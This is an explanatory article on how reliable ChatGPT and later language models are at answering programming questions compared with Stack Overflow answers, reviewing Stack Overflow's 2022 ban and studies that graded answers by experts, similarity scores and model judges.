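# How reliable ChatGPT's answers to programming and security questions are, compared with human answers on Stack Overflow

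## Stack Overflow, ChatGPT and what counts as a reliable answer

Stack Overflow is a public website, open since 2008, where programmers ask one another technical questions and the answers stay available to anyone who later has the same problem. ChatGPT, a chat program that OpenAI released on 30 November 2022, answers almost any question within seconds. Many programmers now ask it or a similar program questions they would once have posted on Stack Overflow. The number of new questions on the site fell from 207,169 in March 2014 to 969 in September 2026, according to Cornelißen (2026) in *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat*, though nearly half of that fall came before ChatGPT existed.

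Since 2023, researchers have studied whether people or chat models give more reliable answers. Their figures differ widely, partly because they defined "reliable" in different ways.

### How Stack Overflow produces an answer

A question on Stack Overflow has a title, a description that usually includes code, and tags for the languages or tools involved. Other users post answers, often several competing ones. Readers vote the answers up or down, and those with higher scores tend to appear nearer the top of the page. Someone who tried the code in an answer can comment that it fails, for example on a newer version, and the author or another user can then edit the answer, sometimes years after it was posted.

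The person who asked can also mark one answer as accepted, meaning that in their judgement it solved the problem. This is weaker evidence than it may sound, because it is one person's judgement of one situation, usually made soon after asking. Votes come from more people, but nobody has to run the code before voting. *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production* (Kim, Vitale and colleagues, 2026) treats votes and acceptance as measures of recognition by the community. That seems the right word, since recognition tends to go with correctness but is not the same thing.

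A small minority of users does most of the regular answering. Kim and colleagues found that about 95% of the 926,739 users who had posted in the year before ChatGPT's release had posted fewer than ten times. Only 2.2% had posted at least ten times with answers making up at least 80% of their posts.

### How a chat model produces an answer

ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program that OpenAI trained on a large amount of text to predict what comes next and then tuned using people's feedback on its replies. To answer a question, the model computes a probability for every possible next word or word fragment. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the reply is complete. The pick usually involves chance, so the same question can get a correct answer one time and a wrong answer another time. A researcher who asks each question only once therefore sees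 just one of the answers ChatGPT could have given.

In its plain form, ChatGPT doesn't run code or look anything up when it answers, and its text is equally fluent whether or not it is true. *SOGPTSpotter* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about how to undo the most recent commits in Git, the tool programmers use to record successive versions of their code. ChatGPT recommended the command `git delete commit` and gave numbered steps for using it, but Git has no such command. An experienced user would notice the error immediately but would be unlikely to ask the question in the first place.

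A model also has a training cutoff, the date when its training data ends. For GPT-3.5, which powered the free version of ChatGPT in 2023 and was the model most early comparisons tested, the cutoff was September 2021. Later versions of ChatGPT can search the web for newer information before they answer, but the answer then depends on which pages the search returns.

The name "ChatGPT" also covers more than one version of the system. In 2023, CIO Dive reported a test by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, in which 52% of GPT-4's solutions to 50 easy coding problems ran as given in March, but only 10% did in June. Much of the drop came from formatting marks that the newer version put around its code and that the test did not remove, so the figures are weak evidence that the model had become worse at programming. But they show why a result for "ChatGPT" should include the version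 and date.

A wrong answer on Stack Overflow is public, so other people can vote it down or correct it. Private conversations with an AI get no such scrutiny and leave no searchable archive, as Kim and colleagues point out. But the two sources are not independent. Stack Overflow said in an October 2026 statement, reprinted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), that AI developers use the site's content to train and improve their models. Some of ChatGPT's answers presumably restate what a Stack Overflow user wrote years earlier, mistakes included.

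### The ban of December 2022 and the policy since

Stack Overflow banned answers written with ChatGPT six days after the program's release. The moderators' main reason, according to the announcement quoted in VICE's *Stack Overflow Bans ChatGPT For Constantly Giving Wrong Answers*, was that "the average rate of getting correct answers from ChatGPT is too low". The error rate alone might not have called for a ban, since people post wrong answers too and voting exists to deal with them. But ChatGPT's wrong answers looked good and took no effort to make, and many of the people posting them had neither the knowledge nor the patience to check them. An expert needs far longer to check an answer than anyone needs to generate one, and Stack Overflow's experts are volunteers. The moderators therefore announced sanctions against users they believed to be posting ChatGPT's text, "even if the posts would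 otherwise be acceptable".

The ban was based on the moderators' experience. In *Are We Ready to Embrace Generative AI for Software Q&A?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) noted that clear empirical evidence on the overall quality of ChatGPT's answers was still lacking, and set out to provide it.

Other communities took the same step. In *The Double-edged Effect of Banning Generative AI on Online Question-and-Answer Communities*, Ma, He and colleagues (2026) counted eighteen sites in Stack Exchange, the network that includes Stack Overflow, that had announced bans by April 2023, and compared them with similar sites that had no ban. After a ban, the number of questions rose by 13% on average, while the share of questions that got an accepted answer within the usual time fell by 3.3%. Both effects came from communities outside science and technology; the researchers found no significant change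 in the technical ones. *Unraveling the Impact* compares Stack Overflow itself with a programming forum on Reddit and finds that answers on Stack Overflow drew more upvotes after the restriction. This is consistent with the ban keeping bad answers out, but does not prove it.

The company's own position wavered. In April 2023 it announced that it would build generative AI into its products. The Decoder reported that some moderators later went on strike, complaining in an open letter that the company had "almost completely" forbidden them to moderate AI-generated posts. DevClass' *Stack Exchange dabbles with AI answers* reported that the ban was still in place after the dispute, when some smaller sites in the network began to try out AI answers that a human user had to approve before they became public.

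*Governance of AI-Generated Content* (Gao, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest recent account of Stack Overflow's rule on AI-generated posts. It compares the policies of 40 platforms, collected between April and June 2025. Stack Overflow was one of two that prohibited AI-generated posts across the whole site. Its rule also covers AI-assisted text and exempts only what users write on their own profile pages. Readers report suspected cases to the moderators as plagiarism, and violations can lead to removal of the post or suspension of the account.

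Stack Overflow's reasons for the ban have changed since 2022. It still warns of invented content in its help pages, but it also argues there that anyone who wanted an AI's answer could easily have got one elsewhere. That argument would hold even if the models made no mistakes, so the continued ban is weak evidence of how accurate current models are.

Stack Overflow now offers AI alongside its human answers. It added its own chat tool, AI Assist, to the site in December 2025, according to its February news post (Stack Overflow, 2026). Stack Overflow's *AI for Developers, by Developers* explains that the tool retrieves relevant material from Stack Overflow and uses a language model to write a reply with it. A separate site for AI agents, programs that carry out coding work largely on their own, opened as a public beta on 10 June 2026. Tech Times' *Stack Overflow for Agents Enters Beta* (2026)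 reports that when an agent solves a problem missing from the site's collection, it drafts a post, which its human operator reviews before publication. Each agent's record counts towards its owner's reputation (Stack Overflow launch post, 2026).

Moderators cannot fully enforce the ban, so researchers cannot be certain that an answer posted since late 2022 was written by a human. Ma, Chen and colleagues ran a detector of AI-generated text over the site, and moderators removed 47 of the posts it flagged. Kim and colleagues generated GPT-3.5 answers to 54,575 questions from the two years around ChatGPT's release and measured how similar in meaning users' answers were to them. Among users who had previously mostly asked questions, the similarity rose after the release, which suggests that some of them had begun answering with a model's help.

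### Correctness, relevance, completeness and timeliness

Correctness is whether an answer's statements and code are right. Researchers disagree on whether one wrong statement makes the whole answer wrong. Under that rule, long answers are more likely to be marked wrong than short ones. Relevance is whether the answer addresses the question asked. Completeness is whether it covers every part of the question and includes what the asker needs to act on it. Timeliness covers two unrelated things: how soon an answer arrives and whether its content is still current.

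Suppose someone asks: "My Python script saves the time of each log-in with `datetime.now()`. Our servers are in different time zones, so the times don't line up. How do I save them in UTC, and what do I do with the ones already saved?" (UTC is the world's common reference time.) The four answers assessed below are invented.

| Answer | Correct? | Relevant? | Complete? | Current? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
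| Use `datetime.now("UTC")`; convert each old time from the zone of the server that saved it | No: the call stops with an error | Yes | Yes | Never worked |
| Use `datetime.now(timezone.utc)` | Yes | Yes | No: nothing on the old times | Yes |
| Use `datetime.utcnow()`; convert the old times as above | Yes: it gives the right time | Yes | Yes | No: Python's developers have advised against this call since 2023 |
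| An accurate guide to showing UTC times in each reader's local zone | Yes | No | No | Yes |

The third answer would have earned full marks in 2021. GPT-3.5's training data ends in September of that year, so it doesn't include the later change in advice. A human answer from 2015 would also miss the change unless somebody has edited it since. Speed is a separate matter, since any of the four answers could have arrived in five seconds or after a week.

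Xu and colleagues had seven programmers judge answers to a sample of 40 Python and Java questions, with separate ratings for different aspects of quality. Of the answers by GPT-3.5, 80% showed a correct understanding of the question, 73% contained no factual error and 52% fully addressed the question. The model's score therefore depends heavily on what graders are asked. At least a fifth of the answers must have been free of factual error without fully addressing the question. One grader complained of a reply that was presented as a solution but had nothing to do with the problem.

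### What researchers compare the answers with

To grade an answer, researchers usually need a reference answer that they treat as correct. In most studies, this is the accepted answer from Stack Overflow. It is a practical choice because the person who had the problem has already approved it, but some accepted answers contain errors.

Using accepted answers as the benchmark tilts the comparison in Stack Overflow's favor. Xu and colleagues, for instance, took only questions that had an accepted answer and more than five upvotes. Such a sample leaves out questions that nobody answered well, along with the failed answers to the questions that remain. The researchers then compared these selected human answers with the first answers ChatGPT produced. This is a fair test of whether ChatGPT matches Stack Overflow at its best, but it overstates how good an answer a programmer can expect after posting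 a new question there.

Training cutoffs also complicate the comparison. If a question is older than the cutoff, the model's training data may include the accepted answer, and a good score could reflect memory. Xu and colleagues avoided this by using questions from 2022, after GPT-3.5's cutoff. However, some of those questions concern software that had changed since the cutoff, and one grader preferred the human answer because it used "the latest knowledge". When a model cannot search, it is hard to rule out memorised answers without penalising the model for outdated knowledge.

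Human graders, finally, do not always agree. Researchers therefore report inter-rater agreement, which corrects for the matches that chance alone would produce. The commonest measure, Cohen's kappa, is

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the share of cases on which two graders agree and pₑ the share on which they would agree by chance. Say that each of them calls 80 of 100 answers correct. By chance they would agree on 68 (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68). If they in fact agree on 84, kappa is 0.16 / 0.32, or 0.5, which is a good deal less impressive than "84% agreement". A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Krippendorff's alpha follows the same idea and copes with more than two graders and with missing labels. Kappa can also compare answerers: Xu and colleagues found a value of only 0.07 between GPT-3.5 and the human authors on whether a question called for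 code in the answer at all.

### The kinds of evidence

In expert grading, people who know the subject read and label each answer. In automatic scoring, a program may run the code against tests, compare the answer with a reference answer for similarity, or have another language model grade it. User studies and surveys record which answers programmers prefer, believe and act on. Code scanning uses static analysis, which checks code for known faults without running it, and is the usual way to look for security weaknesses in code that otherwise works.

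Most researchers who compared ChatGPT directly with Stack Overflow tested models from 2022 to 2024, and the models of late 2026 are far stronger. GPT-3.5 wrote its answer in one pass, from training data that ended in September 2021. By December 2025, the assistant on Stack Overflow's site was retrieving existing answers before it wrote. In June 2026, the company opened a new site for agents that work through bugs in real software and then write up the fix. The 52% that Xu and colleagues measured applies to GPT-3.5 in 2023 and is not a sound estimate for models in use today.

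## Answers graded by experts

An expert can run the code in an answer, check its claims against the documentation and notice when it solves a different problem from the one in the question. Quicker methods rarely do all three. But expert grading is slow, which keeps the samples small, and graders have to decide how much error to tolerate before marking an answer incorrect. Three teams used expert grading on answers from OpenAI models of 2022 and 2023. They judged between just under half and about three quarters of the answers correct, and differences in the grading rules probably explain much of that spread.

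### When one error makes an answer wrong

Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2024), in *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, graded the largest sample, 517 answers. They selected questions from a March 2023 copy of Stack Overflow, balancing them by popularity, age and type. About a third came from the most viewed 10% (some 28,750 views on average), another third from the middle of the ranking, and the rest from the least viewed 10% (42 views on average). 266 questions were posted before ChatGPT's release and 251 after. The sample split almost evenly into conceptual questions (what something means or how it works), how-to questions and debugging questions (why a piece of code fails). A program sorted the questions into types by their titles and was right 78% of the time, so the researchers checked each one by hand and removed the misfiled ones.

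A balanced sample is useful for comparing kinds of question, but it makes the overall error rate harder to interpret because real questions don't arrive in those proportions. Nearly half the sample came from a period of about four months, although Stack Overflow had been running for more than fourteen years. Error rates varied with a question's popularity and age, so a different mix would have produced a different overall rate. Chance matters less, because with 517 answers it would typically move the overall rate by no more than about four percentage points either way.

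The researchers pasted each question's title, description and tags into the free version of ChatGPT (GPT-3.5). They opened a new chat each time so that earlier questions could not affect the reply, kept the first answer, and asked no follow-up questions. A programmer whose code fails can paste the error message back into the chat and may get a correction. Some of the errors in these first answers might therefore have been fixed quickly in practice, but the study can't be used to estimate how many.

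Two of the researchers then labelled the answers sentence by sentence. To do this consistently they needed a codebook, a list of labels with a definition for each. They built it in rounds:

- After labelling five answers each and comparing notes, they had 24 labels.
- They applied these separately to 20 new answers and reached a kappa of only 0.45, which they judged too low to go on. (They used Fleiss's kappa, a relative of Cohen's.)
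- They merged some labels, redefined others and relabelled ten of the same answers, which brought kappa to 0.79.
- With the list down to 19 labels, they tried 20 fresh answers and reached 0.83.

They then divided the remaining answers between them. The whole process took about 216 person-hours, or roughly 25 minutes per answer.

A kappa of 0.83 is high, but it was calculated from 20 answers graded by two people who had spent weeks agreeing on what the labels meant. Most of the 517 answers had only one grader. Kappa also measures only whether graders agree, and two people who misunderstand a library in the same way will still agree. Both graders also knew that every answer came from ChatGPT.

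The graders marked an answer incorrect if it contained even one of four kinds of error: a false statement of fact, a conceptual error (usually a misreading of the question), faulty code or a misused technical term. They found 52% of the answers incorrect, 35% incomplete and 77% wordy, meaning that the answer contained repetition, background the asker didn't need or irrelevant material.

An answer counted as incorrect if it contained even one error, so the 52% does not mean that ChatGPT failed to solve half the problems. If an answer makes 20 statements, each with an independent 3.5% chance of being wrong, it has a 51% chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.965²⁰ = 0.51), even though 96.5% of such statements are true. Real errors were less evenly spread. Kabir and colleagues observed that most of the text was wrong in some answers and only a few lines in others. Their totals do not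 separate the two groups, so the 52% includes answers that would have wasted a programmer's afternoon as well as any that gave a working solution but misused a term.

### What the accepted answer can and cannot settle

Kabir and colleagues checked each ChatGPT answer against the accepted answer on Stack Overflow, as well as documentation, tutorials and blog posts. They did not apply the same 19 labels to the accepted answers, so there is no human error rate to compare with ChatGPT's 52%. This is the study's most important limitation for anyone choosing between the two sources. Human answers would surely have failed the one-error rule some of the time. A human error rate of 10% would make ChatGPT look very poor by comparison, while a rate of 40% would make the two look fairly similar. In a separate part of the study, twelve programmers rated the human answers as more correct, but that part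 used only eight questions.

*Gender Disparities in StackOverflow's Community-Based Question Answering* (2026) partly tests how far a grader can trust an accepted answer. Evaluators who saw only the text of the questions and answers chose the best answer to each of 184 questions, and their choice matched Stack Overflow's in 66% of cases. The mismatches don't measure how often accepted answers are wrong, because two answers can both be correct when only one can be "best", and the person who accepted an answer may have tried the code, which is better evidence than reading it.

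In *How Close Is ChatGPT to Developer Judgment?*, Reis, Maia and Dantas tested whether GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model released in 2025, could pick the most accurate of five human answers to a question. They used 776 Java questions on which the accepted answer also had the highest score from readers. The model picked the accepted answer 56% of the time, compared with the 20% expected by chance. For the other 343 questions, two evaluators with long experience of Java rated the model's choice from 1 to 5. They gave 235 of these answers (69%) a 4 or a 5, meaning that the answer solved the problem without changes or with only a few adjustments.

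In 107 of the 343 cases, the answer GPT-4.1 chose had not yet been written when the asker accepted another. For example, one Java question and its accepted answer were posted on the same day in September 2008, but the answer GPT-4.1 chose was posted in January 2017. The evaluators did not rate the accepted answers on the same scale, so the study cannot show which was better. It suggests that many questions have more than one good answer, and that a grader who treats the accepted answer as the only right one will mark correct answers wrong.

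Kabir and colleagues seem to have avoided the worst of this problem, because they recorded agreement with the accepted answer separately from correctness. They found that 78% of ChatGPT's answers were inconsistent with the accepted one, but an answer could earn that label by offering four solutions where the human had offered one. The 78% therefore shows how often ChatGPT answers differently and is very weak evidence about whether it is right. The finding that 52% of its answers contained incorrect information is more reliable, because the graders could consult other sources when the two answers differed.

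### Grading the human answers as well

Xu and colleagues had human and GPT-3.5 answers graded in the same way. Each of their 40 Java and Python questions went to two of seven raters, all of whom had at least two years' experience with the language. The raters read the question and then the two answers, in random order and without being told which was which. They could skip any question they knew too little about or had seen before, and they were not allowed to look up the original post. Of the 80 assessments, raters left 14 blank for lack of knowledge, leaving about 66.

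| What the raters decided | Human answers | GPT-3.5 answers |
|---|---|---|
| The answer understands the question | 95% yes, 3% partly, 2% no | 80% yes, 11% partly, 9% no |
| The answer fully addresses the question | 84% yes, 2% partly, 14% no | 52% yes, 21% partly, 27% no |
| The answer contains a factual error | 2% yes, 98% no | 27% yes, 73% no |

(By coincidence, 52% is a headline figure in both studies. In Kabir and colleagues' it is the share of answers with an error, and here it is the share that fully addressed the question.)

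According to the raters' comments, one GPT-3.5 answer stated that a Java library was no longer in active development, when new versions were still coming out. Another mostly repeated the asker's code with small changes and would not have compiled. A programmer could discover the second mistake within a minute by trying the code. The first is more troublesome, because someone might abandon a good library and never find out that the claim was false.

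In 14% of assessments, the rater thought the human answer did not address the question, although it had satisfied the person who asked. Raters found a factual error in the human answer in only one of the 66 assessments (2%), compared with about 18 for GPT-3.5. That gap is too large to be explained by chance, but the human error rate is very uncertain. A true rate of up to about 8% would be compatible with the data, so these figures do not establish that GPT-3.5 made thirteen times as many factual errors as people do.

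The comparison may have been biased against ChatGPT, partly because of how the human answers were selected, as described earlier. Also, although the source of each answer was hidden, the raters correctly guessed which one came from ChatGPT for 86% of the questions, from cues such as its lack of emotion or redundant detail. A rater who expects ChatGPT to be wrong may well read its answers more suspiciously.

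The design probably also helped the model because raters didn't have to run any code. An error counted only if a rater noticed it, and errors in a fluent answer are easy to miss. Kabir and colleagues spent much longer on each answer, counted more kinds of error, and found errors in about twice as large a share of GPT-3.5's answers. The two samples differ in other ways, so this comparison is only weak evidence, but a more thorough reading might well have raised the 27%, and perhaps the 2% too.

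The raters also scored each answer from 1 to 5 for correctness, usefulness, readability, conciseness and other qualities, and gave it an overall mark. The human answers averaged higher on every quality, though the gaps in readability and clarity were small. Overall they scored 10% higher. The human answer got the better overall mark in 54% of responses and ChatGPT's in 11%, and the rater had no preference in the remaining third or so. So even in 2023, GPT-3.5 did at least as well as selected human answers in nearly half of the responses.

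For two popular languages, good Stack Overflow answers were clearly more reliable than GPT-3.5's first replies. This finding is narrow, but it comes from comparing two graded sets of answers, which the larger study did not do.

### When any working solution counts

Hasan, Hasan and colleagues (2024), in *An exploratory analysis of Community-based Question-Answering Platforms and GPT-3-driven Generative AI*, reported higher figures, with an accuracy of 71% for JavaScript and 75% for Python. They refer to "ChatGPT", but their answers came from text-davinci-003, which they class as GPT-3. It is a text-completion model, not the chat model behind the free ChatGPT of 2023. The model was unlikely to have seen the questions, which all dated from 2022, because its training data ended in June 2021.

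The researchers drew 100 questions at random for each language. The lead author, who had nine years' experience with JavaScript and five with Python, spent about 220 hours studying and labelling them. An answer counted as correct if it proposed the same solution as the accepted answer or another upvoted answer, if its code produced the desired result when the grader ran it, or if the software's documentation supported it. A second rater graded everything independently, and the two raters' agreement had a kappa of 0.86 before they resolved their differences by discussion.

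This rule is more lenient than the one Kabir and colleagues used. An answer with a working fix and a false explanation of why it works would probably pass here but fail their sentence-by-sentence check. The questions may also have been easier, since they concerned two of the most widely used languages, while a third of Kabir and colleagues' sample came from the least viewed questions on the site. The scores of around 73% under this rule and 48% under theirs are therefore compatible, and they don't show that text-davinci-003 was the better model.

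The model answered only 82 of the 100 JavaScript questions and 95 of the 100 Python questions, and the researchers counted each missing answer as incorrect when they calculated the percentages.

| Out of 100 questions | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Correct, as a share of those answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JavaScript | 71 | 11 | 18 | 87% |
| Python | 75 | 20 | 5 | 79% |

The model did better on Python than on JavaScript if every question counts, but worse if only the answered ones do. Either measure is defensible, but the number of wrong answers is perhaps the most informative about reliability. A programmer who gets no answer loses a few seconds and knows to look for help elsewhere, but a wrong answer may go unnoticed. By that measure, the model was less reliable for Python, where it gave 20 wrong answers, than for JavaScript, where it gave 11.

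The researchers put 4,032 questions to the model and discarded every reply shorter than 20 words as invalid. That left 2,693, so a third of the questions had produced nothing usable. In the graded sample, only 23 of 200 questions, or about 12%, went unanswered. The paper does not explain the difference, but the graders may have drawn their sample after most of the failures had been removed. If so, the share of all questions that the model answered correctly would be closer to a half than to three quarters.

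Hasan and colleagues set out to test whether the model was more accurate than the accepted answers, but their method could not determine this because it treats the accepted answer as correct. Human accuracy is therefore 100% by definition, and the model can at best match it. Their conclusion that the model outperformed people is about qualities such as brevity, readability and positive tone, which they measured automatically.

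Fourteen software professionals, each with at least five years' experience, compared the two kinds of answer. 57% (eight people) favored the human answers for accuracy and examples, while 65% favored ChatGPT's for readability, conciseness and explanation. But they judged only two questions, one for each language, and the survey is too small to support a general claim about which source experts find more accurate.

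### Models of 2025 and 2026

As of December 2026, there appears to be no published study in which experts grade the correctness of Stack Overflow answers and a 2025 or 2026 model's answers side by side. This is a serious gap that older results cannot fill. One 2026 study compares recent models with accepted answers but does not measure correctness, and another measures correctness but does not grade human answers.

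Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Over-Answer*, compared language models' answers with human answers to questions about hardware description languages, such as Verilog and VHDL, which engineers use to specify the behavior of digital circuits. They drew 363 questions from a collection of 6,246 with accepted answers on Stack Overflow and gave each one to a randomly chosen model (GPT-5.4, Gemini-3.1, Qwen3.5 or DeepSeek-V4). Nineteen engineers with one to three years' experience then compared the models' answers with the accepted ones.

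The engineers judged that 51% of the model answers fully covered the core of the accepted answer, 41% covered part of it and 8% missed it completely. Hu and colleagues stress that these figures are not accuracy rates. An answer that misses the accepted solution may offer another that works equally well. The engineers also had no category for false statements, which may appear even in an answer that covers the accepted solution. The paper's abstract nevertheless describes the models as supplying correct content, which is more than the measurements show.

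The clearest result is that the model answers contained far more unnecessary material than the human ones. The engineers marked 66% of the model answers as redundant, against 4% of the human ones, usually because the model had offered several overlapping or alternative solutions. They found unnecessary background or summaries in 69% of the model answers and 6% of the human ones. By a separate automated count, the average model answer contained four distinct solutions, and GPT-5.4's contained more than five. The reader then has to work out which one to use, a choice an expert would normally help settle. Kabir and colleagues found 77% of GPT-3.5's answers wordy. The two studies cover different fields and used different graders, but wordiness seems to have persisted while much else has changed.

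An answer with four solutions has four chances to include the accepted one, so some of the measured agreement could come from the number of solutions. Hu and colleagues found some evidence against this. They built a system in which several AI agents debate the solutions and remove the weaker ones. The system cut the number of solutions by 37%, yet agreement with the accepted answers rose slightly for the two models they checked, so most of the discarded solutions apparently contributed little to the agreement.

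The grading was weaker than in the earlier studies. The engineers saw a label showing which answer was human and which came from a model, so prejudice for or against AI could have affected their grades. Most questions had only one grader, although a second person relabelled a subset, and agreement between the two had a kappa of 0.84. The models may also have seen the accepted answers during training, since all the questions were older than the models.

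GPT-4.1 had evidently memorised parts of Stack Overflow in some detail. In an early version of their experiment, Reis and colleagues labelled the five answers to each question with their real Stack Overflow ID numbers. For 96 of the 776 questions, the model replied with the ID number of an answer that was on the same Stack Overflow page but not among the five it had been given.

*RubberDuckBench* (Mohammed, Ayad and colleagues, 2026) tested correctness much more carefully, but on a different kind of question. The researchers derived 15 questions from comments that developers made while reviewing pull requests (proposed changes to a project) on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. The questions are about Java, Python and C++ projects, and each is tied to a particular line of code. They are harder than typical Stack Overflow questions in that the model has to reason about how one project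 behaves, and general knowledge of the language isn't enough.

For each question, the researchers wrote a small program demonstrating the right answer and then a detailed marking scheme, which took about 12 person-hours to prepare. They asked each of 20 models, most of them from 2025, every question three times, and three of the researchers marked all the replies by hand. Their scores agreed almost perfectly, with an intraclass correlation (a measure of agreement for numerical scores, on which 1 is perfect) of 0.991. This is much better agreement than in the early studies, probably because the marking schemes replaced a general judgement of whether an answer is correct with a list of specific points to look for.

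The models scored 60% of the available marks on average. Grok 4 scored highest with 69.3%, followed by Claude Opus 4 with 68.5% and GPT-5 with 67.8%, but the differences among the leading models were not statistically significant. Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4 each got full marks in all three attempts on 2 of the 15 questions, and no other model did so on more than one. On average, the models made a false or invented statement when answering 58% of the questions.

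That 58% is close to the 52% that Kabir and colleagues reported for GPT-3.5, but the similarity doesn't show that models failed to improve over the two years between, because the questions were different and mostly harder. There were also only 15 questions, so a single one changes a model's rate by almost seven points. Newer models have since replaced the ones at the top of the table. The result supports the narrower conclusion that in 2025, leading models still regularly included false statements in answers about unfamiliar code, so a programmer could not safely trust every sentence.

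Full marks also required a complete answer, so an answer could be entirely true and still lose marks by leaving something out. For example, one question asks whether it matters which of two operations a piece of C++ code uses to look up an entry in a table. To earn all seven points, an answer must say that there is a difference, explain what each operation does when the entry doesn't exist, add that the entry cannot be missing in this code, and point out that only one of the two operations is allowed in that place.

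Mohammed and colleagues graded no human answers, so we don't know how people would score on the same scheme. In the original discussion, a reviewer asked why the code's author had switched from one operation to the other, and the author explained in a few lines that the old one could also insert new entries. The comparison is rough because the question was worded differently, but that reply met nearly all of the scheme's criteria. It would probably also have fallen short of full marks, because the author did not mention that the code never looks up a missing entry.

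## Answers scored automatically, and benchmarks built from Stack Overflow questions

Kabir and colleagues spent about 25 minutes grading each answer. At that rate, one person would need nearly ten working weeks to grade a single model on 925 questions, the size of one of the tests described below, and would have to start again with every new model. A program is far quicker, but it has to replace the grader's judgement with a measure it can calculate. The simplest is how closely an answer resembles one that a person has already accepted.

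### Similarity to the accepted answer

The usual measure of resemblance is cosine similarity. A program turns each answer into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and computes the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

cos θ = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a · b means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the results, and |a| is the length of a, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The scale runs from −1 to 1, where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction and 0 means they are unrelated.

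The simplest kind of vector lists how many times each word appears in an answer. Suppose someone asks how to sort a Python list called `nums` from largest to smallest, and the accepted answer is "Use `sorted(nums, reverse=True)`". This answer has five different words, each used once, so its vector has length √5. Two other answers compare with it as follows.

| Answer | Does it work? | a · b | Lengths multiplied | Similarity |
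|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Use `sorted(nums, reverse=False)`" | No: it sorts from smallest to largest | 4 | √5 × √5 = 5 | 0.80 |
| "Call `nums.sort()` and then `nums.reverse()`" | Yes | 3 | √5 × √9 ≈ 6.7 | 0.45 |

The wrong answer shares four of its five words with the accepted answer. The correct answer shares only `reverse` and `nums`, which it uses twice.

Researchers use a more refined vector called an embedding, which is produced by a language model. Texts about similar things get similar embeddings even if their wording differs. With embeddings, the second answer would score higher, because `sort` and `sorted` would count as related. But the first answer would probably still score very high, because an embedding mostly reflects what a text is about, and changing `True` to `False` hardly alters that.

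Da Silva, Samhi and Khomh (2025), in *LLMs and Stack Overflow discussions*, used an answer's similarity to the accepted answer as a proxy for its reliability. They randomly selected 384 questions from the five months before ChatGPT's release and 384 from the five months after. They asked GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-2-7b, a small Meta model that people can run on their own machines, each question once. GPT-3.5's answers had an average similarity of 0.644 for the earlier questions and 0.640 for the later ones. LLaMA-2-7b's averaged 0.616 and 0.619.

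GPT-3.5's lead was statistically significant but small. The reported effect size, a Cliff's delta of 0.1, means a randomly chosen GPT-3.5 answer would outscore a randomly chosen LLaMA-2-7b answer only about 55% of the time.

Da Silva and colleagues took the scores as a sign of good reliability, but the scores don't support that conclusion. A similarity of 0.64 does not mean that 64% of the answers are right. The researchers did not measure how a second good human answer to the same question typically scores against the accepted one, or how a bad answer scores, and the similarity is hard to interpret without both.

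Their own examples show that similarity scores can be high for a wrong answer and low for a correct one. One user asked how to list the keys in a Java map (a table of keys and values) whose values are null. LLaMA-2-7b's code wrongly collected the null values instead of the keys, but the answer scored 0.89, while GPT-3.5's correct answer scored 0.92. Another user wanted to export a PDF with a fillable text box from Power BI, a Microsoft reporting tool. The accepted answer was that this was impossible. GPT-3.5 gave the same answer and added some alternatives, but its answer scored 0.10.

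A high score could also arise because the Stack Overflow answer itself came from ChatGPT. Among questions posted after ChatGPT's release, GPT-3.5 scored highest (0.92) on one about a web page whose text did not resize. The Stack Overflow reply was a tidy four-point checklist that reads much like ChatGPT's own work. Perhaps a person wrote it, but if someone pasted it from ChatGPT, the score compares the model with itself. Such cases were probably too few to matter much here, as the averages before and after the release were almost identical, but they could distort a similar study of more recent questions.

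Xu and colleagues reported a much higher similarity, 0.86, for GPT-3.5's answers to 442 Python and 182 Java questions. Both teams tested the same model, and Xu and colleagues' questions came from 2022, so they overlap in date with Da Silva and colleagues' earlier set. Most of the gap is probably due to the teams' different embedding models. Scores from different embedding models are not on a common scale, so 0.86 in one study may be no better than 0.64 in the other.

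When Xu and colleagues had people rate a sample of the same answers, GPT-3.5 fully addressed the question 52% of the time and the human authors 84%. This is consistent with the 0.86, because two answers to one question will usually mention the same library, repeat parts of the same code and use the same technical terms, which raises their similarity. Whether an answer solves the problem may depend on a single line. A reply that mostly repeats the asker's own code, as one of GPT-3.5's did, can easily resemble a good answer.

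In their comparison of length, the human answers to the Python questions averaged 323 words and GPT-3.5's averaged 172, but GPT-3.5 gave the longer answer to 235 of the 442 questions. The averages are misleading because a minority of very long human answers must have raised the human average.

### Language models as judges

A model judge, a language model that grades answers in place of a person, can in principle detect that `reverse=False` is wrong. Da Silva and colleagues also tried this method, using GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-2-7b to rate how close each answer was to the accepted one, from "very low" to "very high". One researcher labelled a sample by hand.

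They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

where Dₒ is the disagreement observed and Dₑ the disagreement expected by chance. They used a version for ordered scales, in which confusing "high" with "very high" counts for less than confusing "very low" with "very high".

| Ratings compared | Alpha |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-2-7b | 0.02 |
| GPT-3.5 and itself, over three runs | 0.34 |
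| LLaMA-2-7b and the hand labels | 0.26 |
| GPT-3.5 and the hand labels | −0.21 |

The last figure means that GPT-3.5 and the human labeller disagreed 21% more than they would have by chance. The models also gave low similarity ratings much less often. The labeller rated similarity as low for about 44% of the sample, compared with 22% for GPT-3.5 and 7% for LLaMA-2-7b. Da Silva and colleagues sensibly declined to draw conclusions from the models' ratings. The hand labels are uncertain too, because only one person assigned them, but whatever the right labels are, a model's ratings are of little use if they change when it rates the same answers again.

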